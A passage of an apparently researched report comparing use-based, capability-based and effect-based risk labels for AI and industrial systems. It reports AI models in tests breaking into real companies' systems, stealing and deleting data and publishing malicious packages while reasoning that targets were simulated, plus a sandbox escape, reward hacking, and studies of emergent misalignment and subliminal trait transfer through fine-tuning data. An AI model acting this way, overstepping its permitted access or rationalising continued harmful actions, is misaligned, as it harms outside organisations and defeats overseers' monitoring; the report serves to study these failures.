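| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this incident in the same depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It took user data from a real company and deleted records | It recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran, and entered a security company's database | It repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation and continued |
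| Internal research model | It broke into unrelated organisations' accounts | It eventually concluded that they were real and stopped |

In all four incidents, the model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor the outside company that built the tests had noticed. On the Cambrian line, engineers had likewise assumed that two parts of a system were separate. Functional safety standards would have required evidence of isolation, which testing the connection before each run could have provided.

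Anthropic acknowledged that a test range containing only fictional scenarios "may appear to be low-risk". This was an informal low-risk label based on the environment's purpose. The label also made the problem harder to notice, because nobody was watching the runs closely enough to catch it. The six runs in the first review were about 1 in 23,500, so a random sample of a thousand would probably have included none.

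In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models seemed to believe everything was simulated. In September it withdrew that account, and it now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Even the research model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it continued in most reruns.

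Both explanations are probably correct. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but a model that stopped at the first clear sign of a real target would have done much less damage when the isolation failed.

Anthropic afterwards tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run and look for sabotage or reckless behaviour. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning that the systems were simulated led the monitor to the same wrong conclusion. This is a common-cause failure, since the same mistake caused both the harmful action and the failure to detect it. Anthropic's newer live monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably.

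Other companies had similar incidents. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The isolation was too weak. Martin reports that models from Google and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a different case, in which AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test and the model took unauthorised actions.

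### Labels based on what a model can do

The EU's AI Act classifies general-purpose models by capability, which can catch abilities that their stated purpose leaves out. A model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Act presumes that a model meets this standard if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it.

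A developer can contest the presumption by arguing that a model above the threshold lacks such capabilities, and the European Commission can also designate a model below it, according to the law firm Freshfields. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on these models list the extra duties that follow, which include testing the model, reducing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents.

A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet these duties throughout a model's life. The final version, from July 2025, names four systemic risks that signatories must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks.

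The largest AI companies have their own thresholds, based on tests of particular abilities. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can develop working attacks of every severity against many well-protected real systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards while Astra was still in development because it could not rule out this rating. It later rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical and released it with safeguards on. AISI said its Zero Energy results supported the rating for both Astra models.

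These thresholds measure a hazard, and safeguards then reduce the risk. For example, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is available to anyone and has safeguards that block hacking and dangerous biology, while Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to selected partners.

### One coding assistant under three schemes

Suppose a small company sells an assistant that helps programmers write and correct code. The company built the assistant by adapting another developer's model. Training that model took 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and adapting it took a further 10²³.

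| Scheme | What decides the label | Label |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, rules for systems | Intended purpose: helping programmers | Not high-risk |
| AI Act, rules for models | Training computation: 5 × 10²⁵ operations | The underlying model is presumed to have systemic risk |
| OpenAI's framework, if applied | Ability in tests | Critical, if the model performs like GPT-6.2 Astra |

The first two labels can both be correct because one applies to the assistant and the other to the model inside it. The model's developer has the duties that come with the second label. The small company would take them on only if it changed the model significantly. According to Slaughter and May, the Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold for this of one-third of the original training computation. Here that would be about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, and the company used less than a hundredth of that.

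This makes sense for testing, since the large developer is better placed to measure hacking ability. But the small company decides what the assistant can access. If it lets the assistant run commands on customers' servers, a mistake could do far more damage than if the assistant only suggested code for a programmer to approve. Neither the intended purpose nor the amount of training computation reflects that difference. Effect-based classification would reflect it, because an engineer would have to ask how much damage the assistant's worst mistake could do, given its access.

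### Where capability labels fall short

Computation is a convenient basis for a label because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when no one can test the model. A common estimate multiplies the number of adjustable values in the model by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data, then by six. A model with 100 billion values trained on 15 trillion tokens needs 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the EU's threshold. A model with 120 billion values trained on the same data needs 1.08 × 10²⁵, which is just above the threshold, though there is little reason to expect it to be much better at hacking.

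The threshold also does not distinguish between the models above it. By outside estimates, GPT-4 had already passed 10²⁵ operations in 2023, yet AISI says the best models in early 2024 could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks. Mythos Preview and the Astra models are very probably above the threshold too. A regulator can use the threshold to choose which models to test, but it gives little indication of how dangerous each one is.

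Testing is more direct, but the result depends on how much computation the tester allows. For its measure of task length, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare them over time. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate the measure. On the simulated networks it allows 100 million tokens, and it expects that Mythos Preview would do better with more. An attacker who allows more tokens could therefore achieve more with a model than the test showed. The lack of defenders in the tests biases the results in the other direction, making models look more capable than they would be against a defended network.

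Restricting access to a capable model also works only until others catch up. The Decoder reported that in AISI's tests on The Last Ones, models that anyone can download were about seven months behind the leading closed models. AISI thought it might have slightly underestimated the downloadable models because it had not tuned them for the tests.

Attackers and people repairing software need to find the same flaws, so a capability label alone cannot be used to tell them apart. Anthropic addresses this by considering capability first and then use. Since October 2026, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to its models, and those who qualify face fewer blocks.

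Thresholds also cover only the hazards that someone has identified. Companies had identified hacking as a hazard years earlier, so they had tests ready when models gained the ability. They had paid less attention to how a model would behave if a test went wrong. The three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July required only basic techniques, well below what Mythos Preview could do in April, so a stricter limit on hacking ability might not have flagged every model involved. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no solution within its permitted limits. It has since added one to its pre-release checks. In a simulated version, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

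## Harmless-looking training data that changes a model's behaviour

The models that gained hacking ability did so while large companies were deliberately making them more capable. A model can also change when a customer trains it on a few thousand extra examples for one narrow job. Since 2025, researchers have found that such training can alter behaviour unrelated to the job, sometimes even when every example looks harmless.

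### How fine-tuning works

A language model contains billions of adjustable values. Its developer sets them by training the model on trillions of words, then trains it further to answer questions helpfully and refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller set of examples, usually prompts paired with the desired answers. After each batch of examples, the training program adjusts the values slightly to make the model more likely to give those answers. A company might fine-tune a model on its old customer-service emails to make it write in the company's style.

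Full fine-tuning can alter every weight in a model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) uses fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. The adapter's rank limits how many different directions the change can take. With either method, the model uses what was changed or added whatever the subject, so training for one task can affect its answers on others.

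### Insecure code and harmful advice

The best-known example is an experiment by Betley, Warncke and colleagues, first released in February 2025 and published in *Nature* as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They found the broad misalignment by accident, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which a user asked for help and the answer was code with a security flaw, given without any warning. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

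The researchers also asked the fine-tuned model eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Its answers included a claim that AI should enslave humans and a suggestion that a user who was tired of her husband consider hiring a hitman. The researchers used a second AI model to score each answer for harm from 0 to 100, and left out incoherent answers. They counted 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers as harmful, compared with none of the original model's. With the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%. They called the effect emergent misalignment.

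They also trained models on other data for comparison:

| Training data | Result on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with no sign that the user wanted it | 20% harmful answers |
| Secure code | No similar effect |
| The same insecure code, but the user asks for it, for example to teach a class | No similar effect |
| Answers that comply with harmful requests | The model complies with such requests, but shows no similar effect |

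The teaching comparison matters most for classification because the two datasets contain the same code and differ only in the request. A reviewer who examined only the code would have to give both datasets the same label. Supplying flawed code for a lesson is helpful, while slipping it to someone who wants a working program is closer to sabotage. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the model responds to the intention the answers imply, as well as to their content.

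A later study, *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), weakens this result somewhat. GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching dataset gave almost no harmful answers to the ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were harmful when the questions were worded like the teaching requests. For GPT-4o, the original model, the figure was only 0.3% under the same conditions. The comparison therefore holds up well for GPT-4o, but a harmless stated purpose did not fully protect GPT-4.1.

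### Why narrow training spreads, and how reliably

Betley and colleagues describe evidence from several groups that one internal feature of a model can drive many kinds of harmful behaviour. Researchers at OpenAI found a "toxic persona" feature that became stronger when they trained a model on insecure code and was then active on questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* offers a reason why training would strengthen such a broad feature. Models can learn to misbehave only on the narrow task, but misbehaving in general is a more stable and efficient solution, so it may be easier to learn.

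The same paper reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment. This is a problem for effect-based classification, which depends on someone foreseeing the worst credible effect.

The effect varies greatly between models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight downloadable models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result), average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The two newest models changed least, which is encouraging, but the researchers suspect that the adapters they used could not reach much of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture. They also trained each model only once on each dataset.

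The models trained on insecure code averaged 0.00 on the original eight questions, so a company that relied on this best-known test would have passed them. But they had become more discriminatory, with a shift of 0.18.

Tests may also overstate misalignment. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same answers with different AI judges and cut-off points and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a small model on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 5.88% of its coherent answers were misaligned. With toilet humour, the rate was 4.52%. They warn that some reported misalignment may be general damage from unusual data. This is a fair criticism of the theory, but it makes classification harder, because few people would label a dataset of odd tastes as dangerous.

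Training data that appears to fix a model's behaviour needs the same scrutiny. In *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a model trained on risky financial advice seemed to recover after only 40 examples of sound advice. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones, and the rapid recovery largely disappeared once the researchers matched the lengths.

### Preferences hidden in number sequences

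A careful reviewer could at least have found the flaws in the insecure code. Betley and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on 14,927 number sequences written by a model told to be "evil and misaligned". The trained model again gave harmful answers, mainly to questions formatted like the training data. Many of the sequences contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666, which a filter could remove.

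In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described a transfer that needs no such visible sign, and called it subliminal learning. A typical experiment has five steps:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love an animal, such as cats.
2. The teacher continues sequences of random-looking numbers.
3. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything except numbers.
4. They fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on the remaining sequences without the instruction about cats.
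5. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) used 25,800 such sequences in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. A student with the smallest possible adapter named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student that had full fine-tuning. They found that penalties meant to keep a model close to its original values also strengthened the transfer. A company might reasonably choose a small adapter because it changes the model less, but that choice would make this hazard worse.

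A toy model with two adjustable values, a and b, helps explain how training on numbers could pass a preference from one model to another. Suppose the model writes the number a + b, its liking for cats is b, and both values start at 0. Training one copy, the teacher, to like cats raises its b to 1, so it writes 1 instead of 0. A second copy, the student, also starts with both values at 0 and is trained to write 1. Because a and b affect the number equally, this training raises both to 0.5. The student ends up with half the teacher's liking for cats, although its training data never mentioned them.

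If the student instead comes from a different model, in which the liking for cats is b − a, the same training again raises both values to 0.5, but the liking stays at 0. Cloud and colleagues argued more generally that, under certain conditions, a student that imitates a teacher with the same starting values moves in the teacher's direction, whatever the subject of the training data. They found no transfer through numbers between models with different starting values.

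Later work shows that a shared starting model makes transfer much stronger but is not necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, compared small models with 160 million parameters. Their control students learned from numbers generated by an unbiased model. The table gives the share of runs in which a student's preference exceeded that of every control, and the median gain in those runs.

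| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting values, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting values, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's sequences with random ones that matched only how often the teacher used each number. In these models, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained, so much of the signal can be a slight preference for certain numbers. A statistical test might detect that preference, but a person reading the file would not. In another family of models, only 5% to 36% of the transfer remained, so number frequency doesn't fully explain it.

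The effect is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a student model that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, but in only 12.9% when they removed the standard opening instructions it had seen during training. They concluded that the effect depended on using a medium-sized adapter, but Feng and colleagues tuned the training separately for each size and found that the smallest worked best.

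### Other ways a trait can travel

Few companies would train a product on number sequences, but companies do use AI models to rewrite text. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that a model's preferences can transfer to another model trained on its paraphrases, even when those paraphrases are faithful. A preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted the preference. Removing sentences that favour dolphins would therefore not have prevented the transfer.

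*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that traits transferred partially between models that process images. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) passed a trait to a student model through an AI judge that only scored the student's own attempts. Because the student wrote the training text, inspecting the judge's writing would not reveal the trait.

Evidence of transfer between different companies' models is weaker. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes an experiment in which ordinary text passed biases between model families, and none of the defences tested could reliably detect them. Feng and colleagues point out that people and AI judges can often find subtle traces of the bias in such text, so the biases may have spread through traces that the filters missed.

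### Countermeasures that can hide the problem

Developers can mix good examples with bad ones, or train the model on good examples afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues tested both methods on GPT-4o, using ordinary questions and versions of those questions that resembled the bad training data.

| Training | Harmful answers, ordinary questions | Harmful answers, questions resembling the bad data |
|---|---|---|
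| 90% insecure code, 10% helpful chat | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes | 0% | 8.7% on a question about a boring fishing trip |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats | 0.1% | 0.41% |

In the first two cases, the model would pass a standard test and still be dangerous for some users. Training on good examples afterwards worked much better, though it did not remove the effect completely.

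Another method, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour appropriate, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and leaves it out when people use the model. This reduced harmful answers to ordinary questions, but some returned when researchers told the model to be direct and honest. It worked better when the model trained on its own answers or on examples that included written reasoning.

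*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) notes that existing ways to prevent subliminal learning require knowing which trait is passing to the student model. Developers often don't know which trait to look for. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests recording which model produced the data and testing that model for bad traits. This seems more practical than searching the data, because a trait that is invisible in a list of numbers may be obvious in that model's answers.

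### Experiments and deployed systems

Nearly all of this evidence comes from experiments in which researchers created the effect on purpose. Betley and colleagues acknowledge that their test questions may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice. A company would probably notice if its support chatbot talked about ruling the world in a fifth of its answers, but it would more easily miss a rate of one in a thousand, or a problem limited to questions about fishing.

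The closest case in real systems is probably the incidents in which Anthropic's models entered outside organisations' computers during tests. Qi, Wright and colleagues, who study misalignment at Anthropic, trained a model that had learned to cheat on its training tasks, which is known as reward hacking. Before this training, the model never made unauthorised cyberattacks. They call reward hacking "a pretty plausible culprit" for the behaviour in the incidents, but this is a hypothesis about those models, not a finding. The hypothesis also concerns large-scale training by the developer rather than a small fine-tune.

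Anthropic says its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It is now fixing or removing training tasks that encourage such behaviour. Those tasks were meant to teach useful skills, so labelling them by purpose would not have singled them out.

### The one-third rule

Under the EU's AI Act, a business that fine-tunes someone else's general-purpose model, like the company with the coding assistant, normally takes on a provider's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than one-third of the original training computation. That figure is a practical guide to the underlying test, which, according to the law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission set the threshold in July 2025. In April 2026, its FAQ still gave the same figure and said that most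 fine-tuning would fall below it.

Suppose a company fine-tunes the earlier example of a model with 120 billion values, whose training used 15 trillion tokens. It uses 6,000 examples, as Betley and colleagues did, of 500 tokens each, or 3 million tokens in total. At six operations per value per token, the figures are:

- Original training, as before: 1.08 × 10²⁵ operations
- Threshold: one-third of that, or 3.6 × 10²⁴
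- Fine-tuning: 6 × 1.2 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10⁶ = 2.16 × 10¹⁸

The fine-tune is about 1.7 million times too small to reach the threshold. The company would need about 10 billion examples instead of 6,000. The model's size cancels out of the comparison, so the ratio would be the same for a larger or smaller model trained on the same number of tokens.

Freshfields explains that a company that doesn't know how much computation the original training took should use one-third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and one-third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. Even the lower figure is about 15,000 times the computation used for this fine-tune.

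The rule is sensible for its main purpose, because thousands of companies adapt models, most of them harmlessly, and making each one document a model it didn't build would achieve little. But the amount of computation a company uses doesn't show what the training changed. A tiny file can have a large effect, as CrowdStrike's did. Capability thresholds would not necessarily help either, because a model can become more likely to cause harm without becoming more capable.

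### Whether another duty would catch the change

If the original provider does the fine-tuning, its duties continue. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that the provider's later training counts as part of the same model's life, and that the one-third threshold applies only to other companies. A provider of a model with systemic risk must therefore keep assessing it. Another company that crosses the threshold has duties only for its own modification.

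The obligations of a customer below the threshold depend largely on how the law classifies the finished product. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and must meet the requirements for data quality, accuracy and risk management. Meeting them could expose the insecure code, but a data check would probably miss the number sequences. Someone would also have to recognise a small fine-tune as a substantial modification before testing had shown that it changed anything important.

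A coding assistant or customer-service chatbot is normally not high-risk under the Act, and fine-tuning it for the same job doesn't change its intended purpose, so the Act would not specifically require anyone to test it again. The EU's revised product liability directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and could make the company pay for some kinds of harm. This gives the company a reason to test, but it becomes liable only after someone has been harmed.

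Effect-based classification would require a new assessment after each fine-tune, whatever the size of the dataset. A basic check need not be expensive. Dubiński and colleagues asked eight questions 100 times each. A company that did the same and found no harmful answers could be about 95% confident that the true rate of harmful answers to those questions was below 0.4% (3 in 800). It would also need questions that resemble its own training data, since the standard ones did not reveal the fishing-trip problem. It would have to test the whole product too, because models judged safe separately can be harmful in combination.

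## What the cases share, where they differ, and the case for classifying by use

A low-risk label rests on five assumptions, and the table shows which of them failed in each case. One is that nothing important has changed, which a company assumes when it fine-tunes a model and does not test it again. Another, labelled "Backstop" in the table, is that something else will catch a failure.

| Case | Label | Who assigned it | Assumption that failed | Did investigators blame the label? | What changed |
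|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Not safety-related | Plant owner, with NRC approval | Worst effect known; backstop | Partly, but mainly training and procedures | Valve-position indicators; a voluntary ranking rule 25 years later |
| Mars Climate Orbiter, 1999 | Not treated as mission-critical | Probably nobody | Worst effect known | Possibly | Board recommended a definition that covers ground software |
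| Browns Ferry, 2006 | Not safety-related | Not reported | Isolation, between low-labelled parts | No | Firewalls |
| Cambrian line, 2017 | SIL 2 | Supplier | Backstop; isolation | No, they blamed an assumption of independence | Speed restrictions survive a restart |
| 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Major | Boeing, on assumptions the FAA allowed | Worst effect known; backstop | Yes, the assumptions about pilots | Software compares two sensors; new FAA guidance |
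| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Data, not code | CrowdStrike | Worst effect known; backstop | Partly, in the company's own analysis | Full tests and staged release for content |
| Chatbots and suicide | Not high-risk in the EU | EU legislators | Fixed purpose | No finding yet | California law; EU proposal |
| Break-ins during Anthropic's tests | Low-risk, informally | Anthropic | Isolation | Partly, along with the models' behaviour | Live monitors; a new pre-release test |
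| Models that gained hacking ability | Not high-risk if sold for ordinary coding | Provider, under EU rules | Nothing has changed | No accident to investigate | Restricted access and safeguards |
| Fine-tuning experiments | Below the EU's one-third threshold | European Commission | Worst effect known; nothing has changed | No accident to investigate | Threshold the same in April 2026 |

In four of the six machine and software failures, engineers had relied on a person or another check that did not work. A change in purpose did not contribute to any of the six. The evidence that purposes change over time comes from the chatbots and the 2016 Tesla crash, so it is much weaker than the evidence that people trust backup checks too easily.

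The labels were also wrong for different reasons. CrowdStrike's was wrong because a file that a kernel driver reads can crash the computer, which anyone who had traced the effect could have known beforehand. Boeing did trace the effect, but it relied on a poor forecast of how pilots would react.

On the Cambrian line, SIL 2 could have been defensible for one of two independent protections, but nobody had shown that the two were independent. Similarly, Anthropic's test environments would have been low-risk if they had really been cut off from the internet, but nobody had shown that they were. A stricter label might have led someone to check, but the fault in both cases was the missing evidence.

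A coding product built on a general-purpose model may deserve its low-risk label at release but no longer deserve it after an update makes the model better at hacking. The chatbot cases differ because none of the EU's high-risk categories named emotional support, so nobody misjudged it under them. The same is partly true of Three Mile Island, since equipment that mattered to safety but wasn't classed as "safety-related" had no category until the NRC's four-box scheme.

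### What the comparison cannot show

The table lists only accidents, so it omits the millions of components labelled low-risk that have never hurt anyone.

The missing count matters because most components have low labels. Suppose that 95% of the components in some industry have a low label and cause 80% of its accidents. Low-labelled components' share of accidents would then be 0.84 times their share of components (0.80 / 0.95), while for high-labelled components the ratio would be 4 (0.20 / 0.05). A low-labelled component would be about a fifth as likely to cause an accident as a high-labelled one, so the labels might be working well even though low-labelled components cause most of the accidents. To judge the labels, researchers would need the number of components at each level, how often each kind failed, and how much the stricter checks had reduced failures among those with high labels.

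The AI cases do not test the EU's AI Act either. Its high-risk rules do not apply yet, and the deaths behind the best-known chatbot lawsuits happened in the United States. We can use the Act's categories to work out how a regulator would have classified those products, but we cannot use these cases to determine what effect that classification would have had.

A machine function and a general-purpose model are also hard to compare. MCAS had one job, a few inputs and one output, so engineers could in principle have listed its dangerous failures. Nobody can do that for a model that answers any question. Lessons about listing the worst effects therefore carry over to AI less well than lessons about isolation and shared faults, which should carry over fairly well because they concern how parts are connected.

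### The arguments for classifying by use

The main argument for use-based classification is that harm depends on context. Arthur Mensch of Mistral AI, a French developer, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2023) that nobody regulates the C programming language on the grounds that someone could write malware in it. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) gives a stronger example, logistic regression. Even this simple statistical formula can produce severe discrimination when a lender or employer relies on it, yet a capability-based label would not flag it.

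The Dutch childcare benefits scandal supports classifying by use. According to Dobbe, the authorities used a risk classification system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Some of those families fell deep into debt. The danger came from what officials did with the scores, and the defenders of classifying by use are right about this kind of harm. The EU's list of high-risk uses would cover an AI system that decides who gets welfare benefits.

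But the argument for classifying by use supports looking at how people actually use a system, which may differ from the use the provider states. On the Cambrian line, reviewers accepted evidence from a French railway where different staff did the checking. Mensch's comparison to a programming language also holds less well now, because GPT-6 Astra broke into a simulated network unaided, while a programming language cannot break into one unless someone writes the attack.

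*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) adds that testing a model on its own cannot adequately reveal concrete harms, because these arise from the model and its application together. The hacking tests only partly support this. They revealed a dangerous ability without reference to any product, but they could not show how much damage attackers would do with it.

Another advantage of classifying by use is that a company can state a product's purpose before building it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that a model's capabilities are hardest to determine during training and may not be settled until it ends. Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise use-based rules, but this difficulty counts in favour of such rules. For machines, the accidents also support classifying by use, since every component was doing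 the job its designers had given it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that legislators can foresee the important uses of general-purpose models, because new models may open up entirely new activities. That may be true of some uses, but emotional support was foreseeable, since people had sought it from a chatbot in the 1960s. If legislators leave out a use they could have foreseen, the use-based label is no better than if the use had been unforeseeable.

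Defenders also want duties to fall on whoever controls the use. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025), published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, compares AI to a hammer, noting that the law punishes someone who attacks a person with a hammer but does not dictate how to make one. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2024), warned that if the creators of general-purpose tools were liable for them, only big businesses with large legal teams could make such tools. He would regulate applications in areas such as health care, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

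Classifying by use works when the user can see and control the danger, as a bank can when it decides how much weight to give a credit score. It works less well when control is split. CrowdStrike's customers could not delay or test the faulty file, and the Lion Air pilots' manual did not explain MCAS. Ball and Ramakrishnan make the same point about deceptive behaviour that a model acquires in training, which its users can rarely detect. Software makers can also change their product after selling it, which a hammer's maker cannot do.

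Perault relies mainly on enforcing existing law after someone has done harm. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) illustrates the difficulty with this approach using a hypothetical AI agent that commits 10,000 successful frauds in a day. The police would have to respond to each one, and the model's developer might face no consequences. Duties on users also leave a gap because, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the AI Act does not require organisations that deploy high-risk systems to anticipate that someone might hijack an agent or use it outside its intended scope.

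Of the arguments for classifying by use, the accidents do least to weaken the one based on regulators' limited capacity for scrutiny. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) defends leaving most AI systems unregulated because regulators can then save their resources for serious risks. Invented numbers can illustrate the strength of this argument. Suppose there are 10,000 systems, 200 of which have a dangerous fault, and reviewers have 10,000 working days. Suppose also that a one-day review finds 5% of such faults and a 20-day review finds 50%.

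| How reviewers spend their time | Faulty systems they review | Faults found |
|---|---|---|
| One day on every system | 200 | 10 |
| 20 days on each of 500 high-labelled systems, which include half of the faulty ones | 100 | 50 |
| The same, but the label covers only a tenth of the faulty ones | 20 | 10 |

Even using a label that misses 90% of the faulty systems works no worse here than spreading the effort evenly. None of the accidents shows that strict rules for everything would work better, and the Kemeny Commission wanted a ranking instead. Three Mile Island does show that concentrated effort can go to the wrong place, because regulators had spent years on large pipe ruptures and little time on small leaks.

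Classifying by use can still produce broad rules, and a broad list of uses can spread scrutiny as thinly as having no list at all. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have covered any AI decision with a material effect on access to jobs, loans or other services. They argue that a business might have had to write an impact assessment because it advertised a job on social media, where an algorithm chooses who sees the post. A court might have rejected their reading of the bill.

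### Asking what each failure would do

The most direct fix is to label every component according to what would happen if it failed. The AI Act applies its failure test only to components of certain products.

A general version would probably have caught the orbiter's thruster program and CrowdStrike's content files, because in both cases a wrong output led to disaster in only a few steps. It might have caught the relief valve at Three Mile Island if the analysts had included what operators would do. It would not have caught MCAS, because Boeing had already asked the question and answered it wrongly. It would also miss harm that occurs without a failure, such as when a chatbot fosters an unhealthy attachment by being as agreeable as its designers intended.

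The time an analysis takes depends on how many combinations of components it covers. Checking 1,000 components one at a time, at an hour each, takes 1,000 hours, or about half a working year. But components also fail in combination. There are 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs, and checking each for an hour would take about 250 working years. Analysts therefore have to choose which combinations to study, and an accident can come from one they leave out.

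Instead of starting from broken parts, analysts can start from the harm. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson helped develop, has four steps:

1. List the losses to avoid, the hazards that could cause them, and the boundary of the system.
2. Draw who or what controls each process, and what feedback they receive.
3. For each controller, find the actions that would be dangerous if someone took them, omitted them or mistimed them.
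4. Work out how each dangerous action could come about.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tried this method on three AI systems, one of which predicts sepsis in premature babies so that clinicians can test for it early. In a case like that, the dangerous action could be a clinician delaying a test because no warning appeared. This can happen even when the software works as designed, so the method can find hazards that a failure test misses. They also report that it exposed hazards that build up from several separate problems, and showed who could reduce each hazard. But they were assessing their own adaptation of the method and did not measure how many of those hazards a simpler check would have found.

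It also takes time. For an insulin-dosing system, the lead researcher met two specialists every month for eight months. For image generators that artists use, the study involved eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. The sepsis case required only one preliminary meeting and a published paper, but few companies would do even that much for every spam filter.

Starting from a ready-made list of hazards takes less work. Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2023) compiled one in *AI Hazard Management* and applied it to an AI system for power grids. For each hazard, such as biased training data, the list shows at which stage of development to look for it and whether engineers can measure it or must rely on judgement. The list mainly covers deep neural networks, and analysts who work only from a list can miss hazards that are not on it.

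### Proof of isolation and the levels in ISO/IEC TR 5469

Requiring proof of isolation would have addressed the Cambrian failure most directly, because someone would have had to look for the shared program thread. It would also have caught the open internet connection in Anthropic's tests. At Browns Ferry, it would have helped only if it had covered devices labelled low-risk that share a network.

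The work required ranges from almost none to a new design. A tester can check for an internet connection in seconds, but finding a shared thread requires the supplier's design documents and an engineer who can read them, and removing it may require separate hardware.

Isolation matters even more for AI because engineers have few accepted ways to show that a learned model is safe. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) notes that IEC 61508 does not recommend AI for functions at SIL 2 or above, partly because AI's behaviour is hard to predict and verify. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, calls it an open question how to verify and validate machine-learning components in such systems.

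In 2024 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical report on the problem, ISO/IEC TR 5469. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical national edition. It sorts AI by its relation to the safety function:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-relevant system, and can make decisions automatically | A model that stops a robot when someone comes near |
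| A2 | Part of the system, but cannot make such decisions | Diagnostics |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automatic decisions | A tool that generates control logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot | A tool that helps develop a diagnostic display |
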